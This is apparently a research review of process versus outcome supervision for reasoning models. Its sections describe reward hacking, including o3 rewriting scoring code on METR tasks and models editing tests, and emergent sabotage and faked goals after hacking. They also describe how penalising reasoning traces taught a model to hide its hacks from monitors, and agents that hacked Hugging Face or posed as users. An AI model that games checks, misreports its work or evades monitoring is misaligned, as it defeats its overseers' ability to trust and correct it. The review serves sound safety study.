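Graders trained on mathematics don't help much elsewhere. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used them to weight votes on university-level questions in 14 subjects. The best one improved on an ordinary majority vote by 4.8 points in mathematics but by only 0.7 points on average in the other subjects. The researchers then had a language model label steps in all 14 subjects. After checking a sample of 90 solutions by hand, they estimated that it had labelled about 75% correctly. But its prompt included the right answer and definitions of good and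 bad steps. When the researchers removed both at once, agreement on the solutions it had marked as correct fell from 83% to 7%, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training, but ten months after releasing the model it published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), in which a language model verifies proofs and its judgement is used to reward the model that writes them. Because a verifier can invent faults, DeepSeek added meta-verification, a check on whether the reported problems are real. The proof-writing model also had an incentive to find and fix problems in its own proof before submitting it. As the proofs got harder to verify, DeepSeek used more computation to check them and improved the verifier with the resulting labels, without human annotators.

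This restores part of process supervision. The verifier judges whether an argument is valid, as OpenAI's labellers did, and a correct conclusion earns no reward if the proof is wrong. But it grades only the finished proof, so the model's exploratory reasoning can still contain steps that nobody has approved. The verifier is also a learned model and makes errors. DeepSeek's precautions deal with some of them, and the company reported strong results in competition mathematics, but a flawed proof that the verifier wrongly accepts could still earn a reward.

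Rubrics extend graded rewards to other kinds of work. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model turns a reference answer into a weighted list of criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. A criterion can concern the reasoning as well as the conclusion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats rubrics both as a supplement to answer checks and as a replacement where no check exists. In one study it covers, combining the two worked better than using either alone. In another, rubrics penalise spurious steps in mathematics that an answer check would accept. This second study is close to OpenAI's original idea, but uses a written standard in place of the labeller.

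A program can sometimes check the steps too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) divides a task among small components, each with rules that its output must satisfy. For example, a program can check that a request to use a tool names an existing tool and supplies the right kind of information. Bhat, who works at CoreThink AI, reports that models with about 30 billion parameters scored 27.8 points higher on average across two benchmarks with this method than with reinforcement learning on the same budget. The method doesn't retrain the main model.

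This resembles Ought's 2022 design more than OpenAI's PRM, because people can inspect the components and know what each is for. But the method chooses and arranges the components by comparing the final output with a known answer, whereas Ought's safety argument depended on nobody tuning the components against an overall score. Bhat also limits the method to tasks with checkable steps, which excludes summarising and open-ended writing.

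### Weighing the explanations

Agrawal and colleagues in 2026 still described verifiable rewards as "a core driver of progress in large reasoning models". That is good evidence about published research but weaker evidence about the companies with the strongest models, which may use step rewards without saying so. Reward hacking has the most direct experimental support among the usual explanations for the publicly visible preference for answer checking. Agrawal and colleagues saw PRM scores rise without any gain in accuracy, and Setlur and colleagues saw a model learn to do nothing but rephrase questions. These were small models, and other training runs in the same period gained from step rewards. Hacking looks like a problem that developers can reduce with careful design, and answer checks let them avoid much of that work.

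Graders also fall behind the models they grade. Before Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, choosing among its MATH solutions by step score gave the right answer 37.3% of the time, against 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, step scores from the same reward model reached 41.1%, and the vote reached 42.3%. They concluded that the original grader was not good enough for the improved model. Agrawal and colleagues likewise found that PRM scores matched correctness less well on harder problems. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best PRM scored 78.3 for finding mistakes, while o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 when simply asked to check the work. An answer key stays just as accurate as the model improves. A developer can retrain the grader, as DeepSeek later did for proofs, but needs a reason to do the extra work.

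The supply of checkable problems probably decided whether developers had such a reason. DeepSeek trained R1 on answer checks where it had answer keys and turned to a learned judge of reasoning for proofs, where checking a final answer is not enough. DeepSeek is only one company, and its methods also improved between the two projects. Still, its choices suggest that it had no general objection to grading reasoning and avoided it when a simpler method would work. The supply of checkable problems also explains why Monte Carlo labels changed so little, since they were available only for problems that already had an answer key.

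Strong base models made the simpler method, answer checking, workable. The R1-Zero method had failed on DeepSeek's smaller models. Partial credit is most useful when a model never reaches a correct answer, which is less common with stronger models. There is good evidence about when answer checks start to work, but nobody has shown that large models gain less from step rewards than small ones, because the published training runs that favour step rewards used small models.

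The cost of labeling steps explains the preference for answer checking less well than it first appears to. Cost was a constraint in 2023, but automatic labels soon removed much of it, and developers still didn't adopt step rewards widely. The remaining problem was quality, because automatic labels were much worse than human ones at identifying bad reasoning.

Of the explanations for why answer checking prevailed, existing infrastructure has the least direct evidence. Programs for comparing answers and running code tests were already available, while a PRM adds another large model that developers have to run and keep up to date. DeepSeek mentioned this burden but published no measurement of it. Convenience more plausibly explains why other groups adopted answer checking after January 2025, when they could copy a published recipe that worked, than why OpenAI and DeepSeek chose their methods.

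## Reward hacking and readable reasoning in outcome-trained models

Ought and Anthropic had warned that a system trained on results would learn to get them in ways nobody approved of. By 2025 several companies had released reasoning models trained largely on results, so outsiders could look for this behaviour. They were unlikely to find it in school mathematics, where it is hard to get a wrong answer marked correct. But reasoning models also learn from programming tasks, and a model that can run code can sometimes change the tests or find the expected answers.

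### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, gives them tasks in software development and AI research. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, one of o1's successors, handled some of these tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already calculated. The code also stopped the scoring program from measuring the real running time, so o3's program seemed almost infinitely fast.

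The rate of cheating depended heavily on the tasks. METR caught an early version of o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated every time. METR suggested that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to cheat. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different agent software.

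These rates are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by reading unusually high-scoring runs and by having another model flag suspicious ones. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older Claude model, each missed cases that the other found.

o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also tried adding instructions to one task's prompt, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR thought this story was obviously contrived, so o3 might behave differently if it believed that the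 stakes were real.

People who did the same tasks earned more for better scores, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating as the models did.

### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning traces for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their tasks, deceived their operators or both. In one, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer and widened its margin of error so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight".

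The 16% is a share of successful runs, so it isn't comparable with o3's rates, which are shares of all runs. It also can't show which companies' models cheat most. The companies could withdraw without notice and remove information about themselves, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The evaluation uses more than 100 coding tasks to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model fails half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and METR considered neither figure reliable (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats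 on software tests*). OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, which if anything makes the unflattering result more credible.

Anthropic gave its own models tasks that were impossible to do honestly and reported falling rates of reward hacking. These results come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Impossible tasks | Model | Ordinary prompt | Told not to hack |
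| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less and, unlike o3, responded well to instructions not to. The measurements from METR and Anthropic don't form a single trend because the tasks and detection methods differ. But the differences between models suggest that developers can reduce cheating a good deal without giving up outcome rewards.

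### Outcome rewards, pretraining and tools

METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including cheating. o3 earned no reward on METR's tasks, so on this view it was repeating a habit from training on similar ones. Anthropic similarly attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing code to fit particular tests at least partly to training that had rewarded it.

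*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) is a broader test that compares models before and after this kind of training, using four pairs such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1. In each of its eight settings, a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format, so the model can make up a summary. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

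In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited the settings more often. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%, and was 56% for DeepSeek's models. Exploitation rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others. This difference would be expected if the models had learned to cheat on programming rewards and the behavior carried over more weakly to other settings.

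But the models in this comparison differ in more than the reward used to train them. R1, for example, also imitated worked solutions and learned from reward models. Some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to reach the point where they could cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether the models cheated during training or whether training gave them a style of reasoning that leads to cheating.

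The setup around a model also affects how often it cheats, as METR's results with visible scoring functions suggest. In the summarising task, telling models that they could skip anything they couldn't do brought cheating below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, which fell to 7%. Forbidding the specific exploit also reduced cheating across the eight settings for all but one model, which had started at a low rate. Developers seldom know the exploit in advance, so forbidding it would probably help less in practice. Tools and prompts explain much of how often a model cheats on a given task, but not the rise within each pair of models, since both faced the same settings.

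### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, including Uesato. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents, and then trained it in some of the coding environments Anthropic uses to train its production models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code or pretending to have acceptable goals.

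Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment directly because Anthropic's models and environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A model earned four points for passing a programming problem's tests and one point for the right format. Three known hacks would make the tests pass. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with the hacks disabled.

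All four models learned to use the hacks under most training settings when the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. Most then did worse than the comparison models on tests of whether they would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Averaged over all the tests, though, even the worst of these models misbehaved only 4% to 6% of the time.

The models that learned about the hacks from documents gave more extreme results. One with 7 billion parameters misbehaved 12.8% of the time overall and framed the colleague in 65% of cases. But its comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour, so it is less clear how much the hacking contributed. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the 120-billion-parameter model became less misaligned.

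This experiment separates the effect of a faulty reward from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, which the before-and-after pairs can't do. As for pretraining, the documents taught the models what the hacks were but mostly didn't make them more likely to cheat. Two of the models began cheating reliably only when reinforcement learning rewarded it, and the other two never did unless their prompts described the hacks. So a model can learn about a hack in pretraining and start using it regularly only once it is rewarded. The wider misbehaviour is harder to attribute, because the documents alone increased it in two models before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own study.

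None of these studies compares outcome rewards with process supervision, which Ought and Anthropic had recommended. Google DeepMind's MONA experiments did, but in small environments built to allow hacking. A direct test would train the same large model on the same imperfect tasks, once on outcomes and once on people's judgements of each step or action, and then count the hacks. There is good evidence that faulty outcome rewards teach models to cheat, but without such a test there isn't good evidence that a large model trained on step scores would cheat less. Learned graders have faults too, as DeepSeek found with its helpfulness reward.

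The warning about gaming has held up well so far. The larger fear behind it, that AI systems could take control from people, remains untested. METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 fairly harmless, mainly because the models were so open about it.

### The case for ungraded reasoning

In a trial with METR, OpenAI ran a classifier over o3's reasoning traces from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries and shared the 15 highest-scoring traces. These contained reasoning about cheating, much like the explanations in o3's output, though often in terse and broken English.

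*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) argued that developers should try to preserve this source of evidence. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute helped write it. Several people who wrote or endorsed the paper had earlier worked on supervising steps or actions, including Baker and Sutskever at OpenAI, and Lindner and Shah, who co-wrote *MONA*.

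Part of their argument rests on how transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading models, process text. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers in order. A result computed in a late layer can reach an earlier layer only if the network writes it down as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can handle therefore has to pass through the written trace at some point. Since models learn from human text, they tend to write these steps in language people can read.

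Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most dangerous acts, such as a model secretly copying its own weights out of a company, to require long planning of this kind. They add that models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to. This tendency is less dependable than the structural limit, but it still helps a monitor catch things it would otherwise miss.

Outcome training helps to keep the trace informative because the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning looks. A developer can train a model's answers to appear honest and harmless while the trace can still contain plans that training would penalise in an answer. Korbak and colleagues feared that this could easily change. Much longer training on outcomes might make traces drift away from ordinary language, and new kinds of network might do their long reasoning without writing anything. They also warned against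 grading the trace directly, whether for valid steps, style or inoffensive content, because that might make it less informative about how the model reaches its decisions.

They recommended that companies measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. If the measure fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model.

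### Doubts about relying on traces

Traces can leave things out. Researchers have given models hints and found that the models used them without saying so. Later in the summer of 2025, METR (2025) reported that when the reasoning was difficult enough that a model needed its trace to use a hint, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. A monitor can therefore be useful even if the trace is incomplete.

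This defence weakens as models get better at reasoning without writing out their steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent gains in this ability already cast doubt on the future of trace monitoring. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that some harmful acts may need little reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more important work. In both cases, a trace that shows nothing harmful is weak evidence that the model is safe.

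Leaving the trace ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays honest, either. Golechha and colleagues didn't grade their model's trace for honesty, but they found that when they penalised the model more for drifting from its starting point, it learned to cheat while its trace described an honest attempt.

Training a model to give answers that look good can also change its trace indirectly, because the same network writes both. METR suggested that developers who find a hack should repair the scoring program rather than punish the model, since punishment rewards the model for hiding hacks better. But according to Korbak and colleagues, if developers keep repairing the hacks that show up in traces, the remaining hacks will tend to be ones that don't appear there.

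*Monitorability Is Trainable* presents the most direct challenge to a strict rule, reporting that models can be explicitly trained to have monitorable reasoning. Monitorability improved in several settings, including in models whose traces had already become less informative. It is unclear whether the gains would last through further training or hold up against a model that tries to evade its monitor. But the result suggests that rewarding informative traces could have the opposite effect to penalising traces for what they reveal.

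### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives an unusually clear example of the second effect. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, but features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who monitored only the language would have concluded that the penalty was working.

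If those features track the real number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it openly mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall in hacking language would then come from the model talking about hacking less, and only a little from the drop in openly mentioned hacks.

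In a comparable run where the grader no longer saw the traces, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though this is a single comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI similarly found in 2025 that training a model not to cheat can make its cheating harder to detect.

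Accidental grading doesn't always have such a visible effect. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company found no clear loss of monitorability after discovering that it had graded traces in several released models. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the scores it gave. In Google's run, by contrast, the penalty targeted shortcuts, which the traces openly discussed.

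Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's analysis. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those. That would be 15 attempts in a million, too few for OpenAI's measurements to detect, but in a very large training run they might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning it. The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed concerning statements of this sort at perhaps 3%.

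Anthropic has made the same mistake. According to the review, 8% of training episodes exposed the reasoning traces of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to grading. The reviewer also warned against focusing only on such accidents, because training on answers, or on the outputs of earlier models, may affect traces more.

### Whether the two positions conflict

In 2023, safety researchers wanted developers to grade models' reasoning to improve it. Two years later, many wanted developers to leave it ungraded so that people could see how models reason. These aims conflict when developers grade the same text that people read to monitor the model, but how badly depends on what the grader rewards.

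A coding agent might write in its trace that the real repair is difficult and that it will edit the test instead, and then do so. If a developer penalises the stated intention, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer editing tests or by no longer writing that it will. If the edit still earns a reward for passing, the second option yields more reward. Google's run combined pressures in roughly this way.

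OpenAI's 2023 labels recorded whether a step was mathematically correct, so a model has to write valid steps to satisfy such a grader and can't merely leave out its intentions. This kind of grading could still make the trace less candid, because a model might omit its false starts or write a tidy derivation for an answer it had reached by other means. Korbak and colleagues listed grading for valid steps among the practices that might reduce honesty, but called for more research on the trade-off. In experiments after its accident, OpenAI trained models to make their traces sound more confident, among other things, and found that various amounts of such training weren't enough to change the traces. This gives some reason to think that mild pressure does limited damage. Neither those experiments nor Google's run measured the effect of large-scale correctness grading.

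Approving actions is the easiest of these ideas to combine with ungraded reasoning. An overseer in a scheme like MONA's could reject the proposed edit to the test without reading the trace, and a separate monitor could read the trace without affecting the reward. Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision had already allowed hours of ungraded thinking. The separation is imperfect because rewarding proposals that look good may also teach the model to reason in ways that look good.

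Korbak and colleagues did not call for an absolute ban on grading traces. They thought it plausible, though far from clear, that some form of process supervision could greatly improve a model's alignment, and that a developer might then reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability.

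## What was predicted about the labs' choices, and how it fared

Most of what safety researchers wrote about process supervision between 2021 and 2023 was advice. Anthropic endorsed it as a direction for training, and Karnofsky suggested it to any company that expected to build transformative AI within a year. Companies can ignore good advice, so the turn to answer checking doesn't show that the advice was wrong. But some writers also predicted what companies would do, and events have tested parts of those predictions.

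The oldest forecast is about AI agents in general. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern argued that competition would favour agent AIs, which act, over tool AIs, which only answer questions or make predictions. The other forecasts are about process supervision. The table gives a verdict on each as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Verdict | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
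| Gwern, 2016: agents will beat systems that only give answers | Right about what companies build | Companies giving up agents because answer-only systems earn more |
| Ought, 2022: outcome training attracts developers more strongly and is harder to leave | Right about the attraction, untested on leaving | A leading company abandoning outcome rewards where they work well |
| A reader of Ought's essay, 2022: developers will face strong pressure to train end to end | Right so far for reasoning models | Disclosure that judgements of steps supplied most of the training signal |
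| Ought, 2022: after early trouble, people will probably switch for high-stakes uses | Untested | A company training its most sensitive agents on approval alone, or declining to when that works |
| Lightman and colleagues, 2023: a negative alignment tax could increase adoption | Right for research, untested for products | A large training run in which step rewards beat answer checks, followed by a company's decision |
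| Byrnes, 2023: the tax might be zero or negative for now, but will become very high | Untested | The same strong agent trained both ways on long tasks |

Ought also wrote that it was "up in the air" which tasks people would solve in which way. The table omits this because no result could have contradicted it.

### Ought's two attractors

Stuhlmüller and Byun called both process and outcome supervision attractors, meaning that a system built one way is hard to change. Once developers have tuned a system's parts together for one overall score, the parts no longer do the jobs they were named for, and supervising them separately again would lower performance.

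A process-based system would need protection against this. Ought imagined a system in which one part proposes changes, with reasons, and another part evaluates the proposals. The evaluator would reject a proposal to alter some weights just because the results improved, since the parts would no longer have roles that made sense by themselves. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that this protection works only inside an individual system and requires a fairly clear line between parts that have a role and parts that don't.

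Stuhlmüller and Byun also knew that precedent favoured training on outcomes. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems and replaced them with networks trained end to end. DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for rewarding outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and a "research aesthetic" that favoured outcomes even where they worked worse. In favour of process supervision, most software in 2022 used little machine learning, and Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that impressive results from process feedback might change researchers' tastes and that laws on algorithmic transparency might also help.

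This is a good list of pressures, and most of them favor outcome supervision. Someone who accepted the list could reasonably have given process supervision less than even odds of prevailing. Stuhlmüller and Byun were trying to persuade people to work on process supervision, which may be why they left the question open.

The reader who doubted the argument asked why anyone would install the evaluator, since whoever ran a real system would be under strong pressure to optimize all of it for results. OpenAI's description of Deep Research, which it trained end to end, fits this prediction well. Another commenter replied that a system trained only on outcomes may misbehave in unfamiliar situations, and that its operators would care about this even if they ignored larger risks. Operators do seem to care, but developers can respond by repairing the tests and rewards without changing the kind of training.

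The sceptical reader thought modular systems might instead survive because they cost less. A company building a robot arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, but joining a general vision network to a general action network would be cheaper because many other products could share the cost of training them. Language-model developers do share training costs, but usually by sharing a whole base model rather than separate modules. The reader wasn't sure whether a model adapted from a shared base would be as safe as a process-based system or only as safe as an outcome-based one. The projects that copied R1's method suggest that its safety depends on the reward chosen by whoever adapts it, and those projects mostly rewarded correct answers.

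There is less evidence for Ought's claim that outcome training is hard to leave. DeepSeek gave up a working step-reward method within a year, then began grading reasoning again when it turned to proofs. So a company can move away from outcome training where it doesn't work, but Ought's claim was about leaving it where it does, and no leading company is known to have tried that.

### A negative tax that did not last

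Lightman and colleagues expected companies to adopt process supervision because of the pressure to deploy the most capable model. That pressure may discourage companies from using a safer method if it carries an alignment tax (a loss in performance), but not if the safer method also performs better. They added that if the result held outside mathematics, process supervision might offer "the best of both worlds".

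Researchers did take up the idea, developing ways to label steps automatically and training small models on step rewards. But by the time companies were building reasoning models, checking answers took fewer resources and seemed to work at least as well. The condition in OpenAI's forecast probably no longer held by the time it could have affected a major product. The general point about competitive pressure held up better than the hope that this pressure would favor process supervision.

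Another limit of OpenAI's measurement is that it compared a PRM with an ORM, whereas a company compares a method with everything else it could do with the same money. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), an essay about safety methods that also improve performance, made this point. Suppose a company can spend a million dollars on step labels and gain five points of accuracy, or spend it on reinforcement learning with answer checks and gain fifteen. The labels have a negative tax compared with doing nothing, but they gain ten points less than the alternative.

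Byrnes expected the tax to change for a different reason. He thought it might be zero or negative in 2023 because AI systems then "aren't that great at figuring things out" or learning from their mistakes. A system with few good ideas of its own loses little when a supervisor has to approve each step. The following year, OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes and change its approach, so this reason for a low tax was already weakening.

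Calling the forecast correct would still be generous, because step rewards lost their advantage, as a reader of Byrnes might have guessed, but mostly for reasons he hadn't given. He expected auditors to miss good ideas because they lacked context, whereas DeepSeek cited unclear steps, poor labels and reward hacking. He was also writing about approving plans before anyone carries them out, while DeepSeek abandoned a method of scoring lines of reasoning. He had warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models.

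Gwern's forecast did better, partly because it made a weaker claim. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that acting makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful, because it can learn what data to seek, how long to think and when to use other software or the internet. Gwern also called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. R1-Zero fits that description fairly well, since the method worked on a strong pretrained model and failed on DeepSeek's smaller ones. In October 2025, *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) reported that many people in Silicon Valley considered 2025 "the year of the agent".

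Critics of Gwern's essay replied that even in agents, most of the intelligence would still come from systems trained to predict static data. They were partly right, because much of what reasoning models can do seems to come from pretraining. Developers could also train an agent on approval instead of outcomes, as in MONA, so Gwern's successful prediction is little evidence about process supervision in particular.

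### Trouble without a known switch

In Ought's most important forecast, Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, it would become clear that supervising process would have been better. They thought people would then probably switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided those systems were good enough to be a realistic option.

Two incidents have since involved the sort of behaviour that Stuhlmüller and Byun were worried about, though neither proves that outcome rewards were to blame. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with one of the investigators, headlined "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious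 code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then posed as a user of the software to persuade the human maintainer that its request was reasonable.

Christiano described the second incident to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. Ought and Karnofsky had credited him with much of the thinking behind process supervision, and he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to Field, he said he saw a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that would slow them down.

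Field reports that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton shared a concern that training gives AI an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people. Systems are now learning to game the grading. Ought wrote something similar in 2022, and the concern partly supports its remedy, process supervision, but also applies to it. Christiano and Hinton were talking about training on human ratings, and a person who approves a plan or a reasoning step is also giving a score. Process supervision limits what a system can gain by interfering with the world, but it still rewards the system for impressing its judge.

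Patel summarizes Christiano as saying that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano thought no single current approach was more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. Developers can fix hacks and improve graders while still rewarding outcomes, so neither remedy requires the switch that Ought expected.

It's too early to call that forecast wrong. The incidents are recent, and a company might change how it trains agents without announcing it. The forecast also depended on process-based systems being good enough, which nobody has shown for long agent tasks. If companies never switch, Stuhlmüller and Byun could say this condition was not met. They saw the danger that these systems would fall short, which is why they wanted people to develop the methods early.

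The forecast also depended on people noticing the problems. In another of the Toronto lectures, Christiano said that AI systems can recognize tests and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, problems may appear less often in tests than in real use, and companies will have less warning before they need an alternative.

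### Whether a safety method has to pay

One explanation for this is that AI companies adopt safety methods only when those methods are also profitable. Process supervision fits this pattern, since it attracted interest while it seemed to improve performance and lost ground when a cheaper method worked. But this case suggested the explanation, so testing it requires other cases.

Training on human feedback is the usual example of a safety method that succeeded commercially. Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 for his alignment work, and it later made chatbots much more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the leading companies adopted it because they needed it to compete, probably not because they were worried about extinction. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which the training improved the abilities of large models, while models with fewer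 than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability, so the alignment tax can be positive or negative depending on the model's size.

This supports the rule less than it seems to, since companies might have developed human-feedback training anyway. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT and had a strong interest in reinforcement learning, and thought the team would have done this or something equally good. If that's right, human-feedback training was a product improvement that safety researchers happened to work on early. In the post itself, Christiano defends his work but rejects the idea that progress in human-feedback training is automatically progress in alignment.

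Anthropic was more hopeful in 2023. It argued that developing human-feedback training was real safety research even though it also generated economic value. It thought showing that alignment work made models more valuable might encourage developers to invest more in safety. Developers may do so, but mainly in the parts of safety that customers notice.

Human-feedback training also combines two aims, being helpful and refusing harmful requests, which developers can separate, as DeepSeek did by using a different reward model for each in R1. Another commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* suspected that rewarding only helpfulness would not reduce a model's abilities and might improve them, since users often complain about refusals. Companies train models to refuse anyway, which counts against a strict version of the rule, unless "pay" includes avoiding scandals and lawsuits. But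 almost anything a company does would qualify under that definition, so the rule would predict little.

The policy of not grading reasoning traces is a better test, because following it may mean giving up a benefit. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes training coding agents with a reward that included the output of a monitor that read their traces. A small amount of this optimization made the agents more capable and better aligned, but OpenAI found that with more, agents could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. A company that never grades traces therefore gives up a modest improvement to keep evidence that it may need later.

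OpenAI and Google have kept to this policy, at least as an aim, and OpenAI disclosed its accidental violations. This is the clearest evidence against the strict rule, but it isn't very strong, because the companies have given up little so far by following the policy and readable traces are also useful to them. Engineers can use the traces to find out why a model failed. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hide the raw text from customers, so it had less need to make the text presentable. DeepSeek, which did show traces to users, graded them for harmlessness and language.

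Some safety researchers expect companies to start grading traces as soon as doing so brings a large benefit. They point to process supervision as a warning about any limit that means giving up a large benefit and prevents no immediate danger. The worry seems reasonable but is untested, because the benefit of grading traces hasn't yet been large enough. The evidence so far fits the weaker claim that companies will give up a small benefit for safety but are much less likely to give up a large one. What counts as large presumably also depends on how far ahead a company thinks its competitors are.

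Companies can also use a method for only some of their training. OpenAI kept process supervision in part of the safety training for its o-series models, where it had written rules for the model to follow but no simple answer key.

### Looking back after o1

In the month that OpenAI released o1-preview, *The case for a negative alignment tax* called o1 the strongest evidence yet that rewarding each reasoning step improves both capability and alignment. OpenAI had not said that it rewarded steps, and later evidence makes it more likely that most of the reward came from correct answers. The mistake is a reason to be careful with hindsight. People who expected safety and performance to go together saw o1 as confirmation, and if they had been right about the training, the same events would now be a standard example of a safety method spreading because it worked.

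Others saw o1 as a loss for safety. *o1 is a bad idea*, published in November 2024, argued that o1 relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which brought AI closer to a point where developers must specify what they want exactly right. The essay also argued that it took AI further from reasoning people could interpret. A commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* ranked four kinds of system from safest to most dangerous:

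1. Language models with a little human-feedback training and a lot of surrounding software.
2. Models trained to write long reasoning traces, with measures to keep the traces faithful.
3. The same models without those measures, so that the traces turn into a private shorthand.
4. Models that do long reasoning without writing it down.

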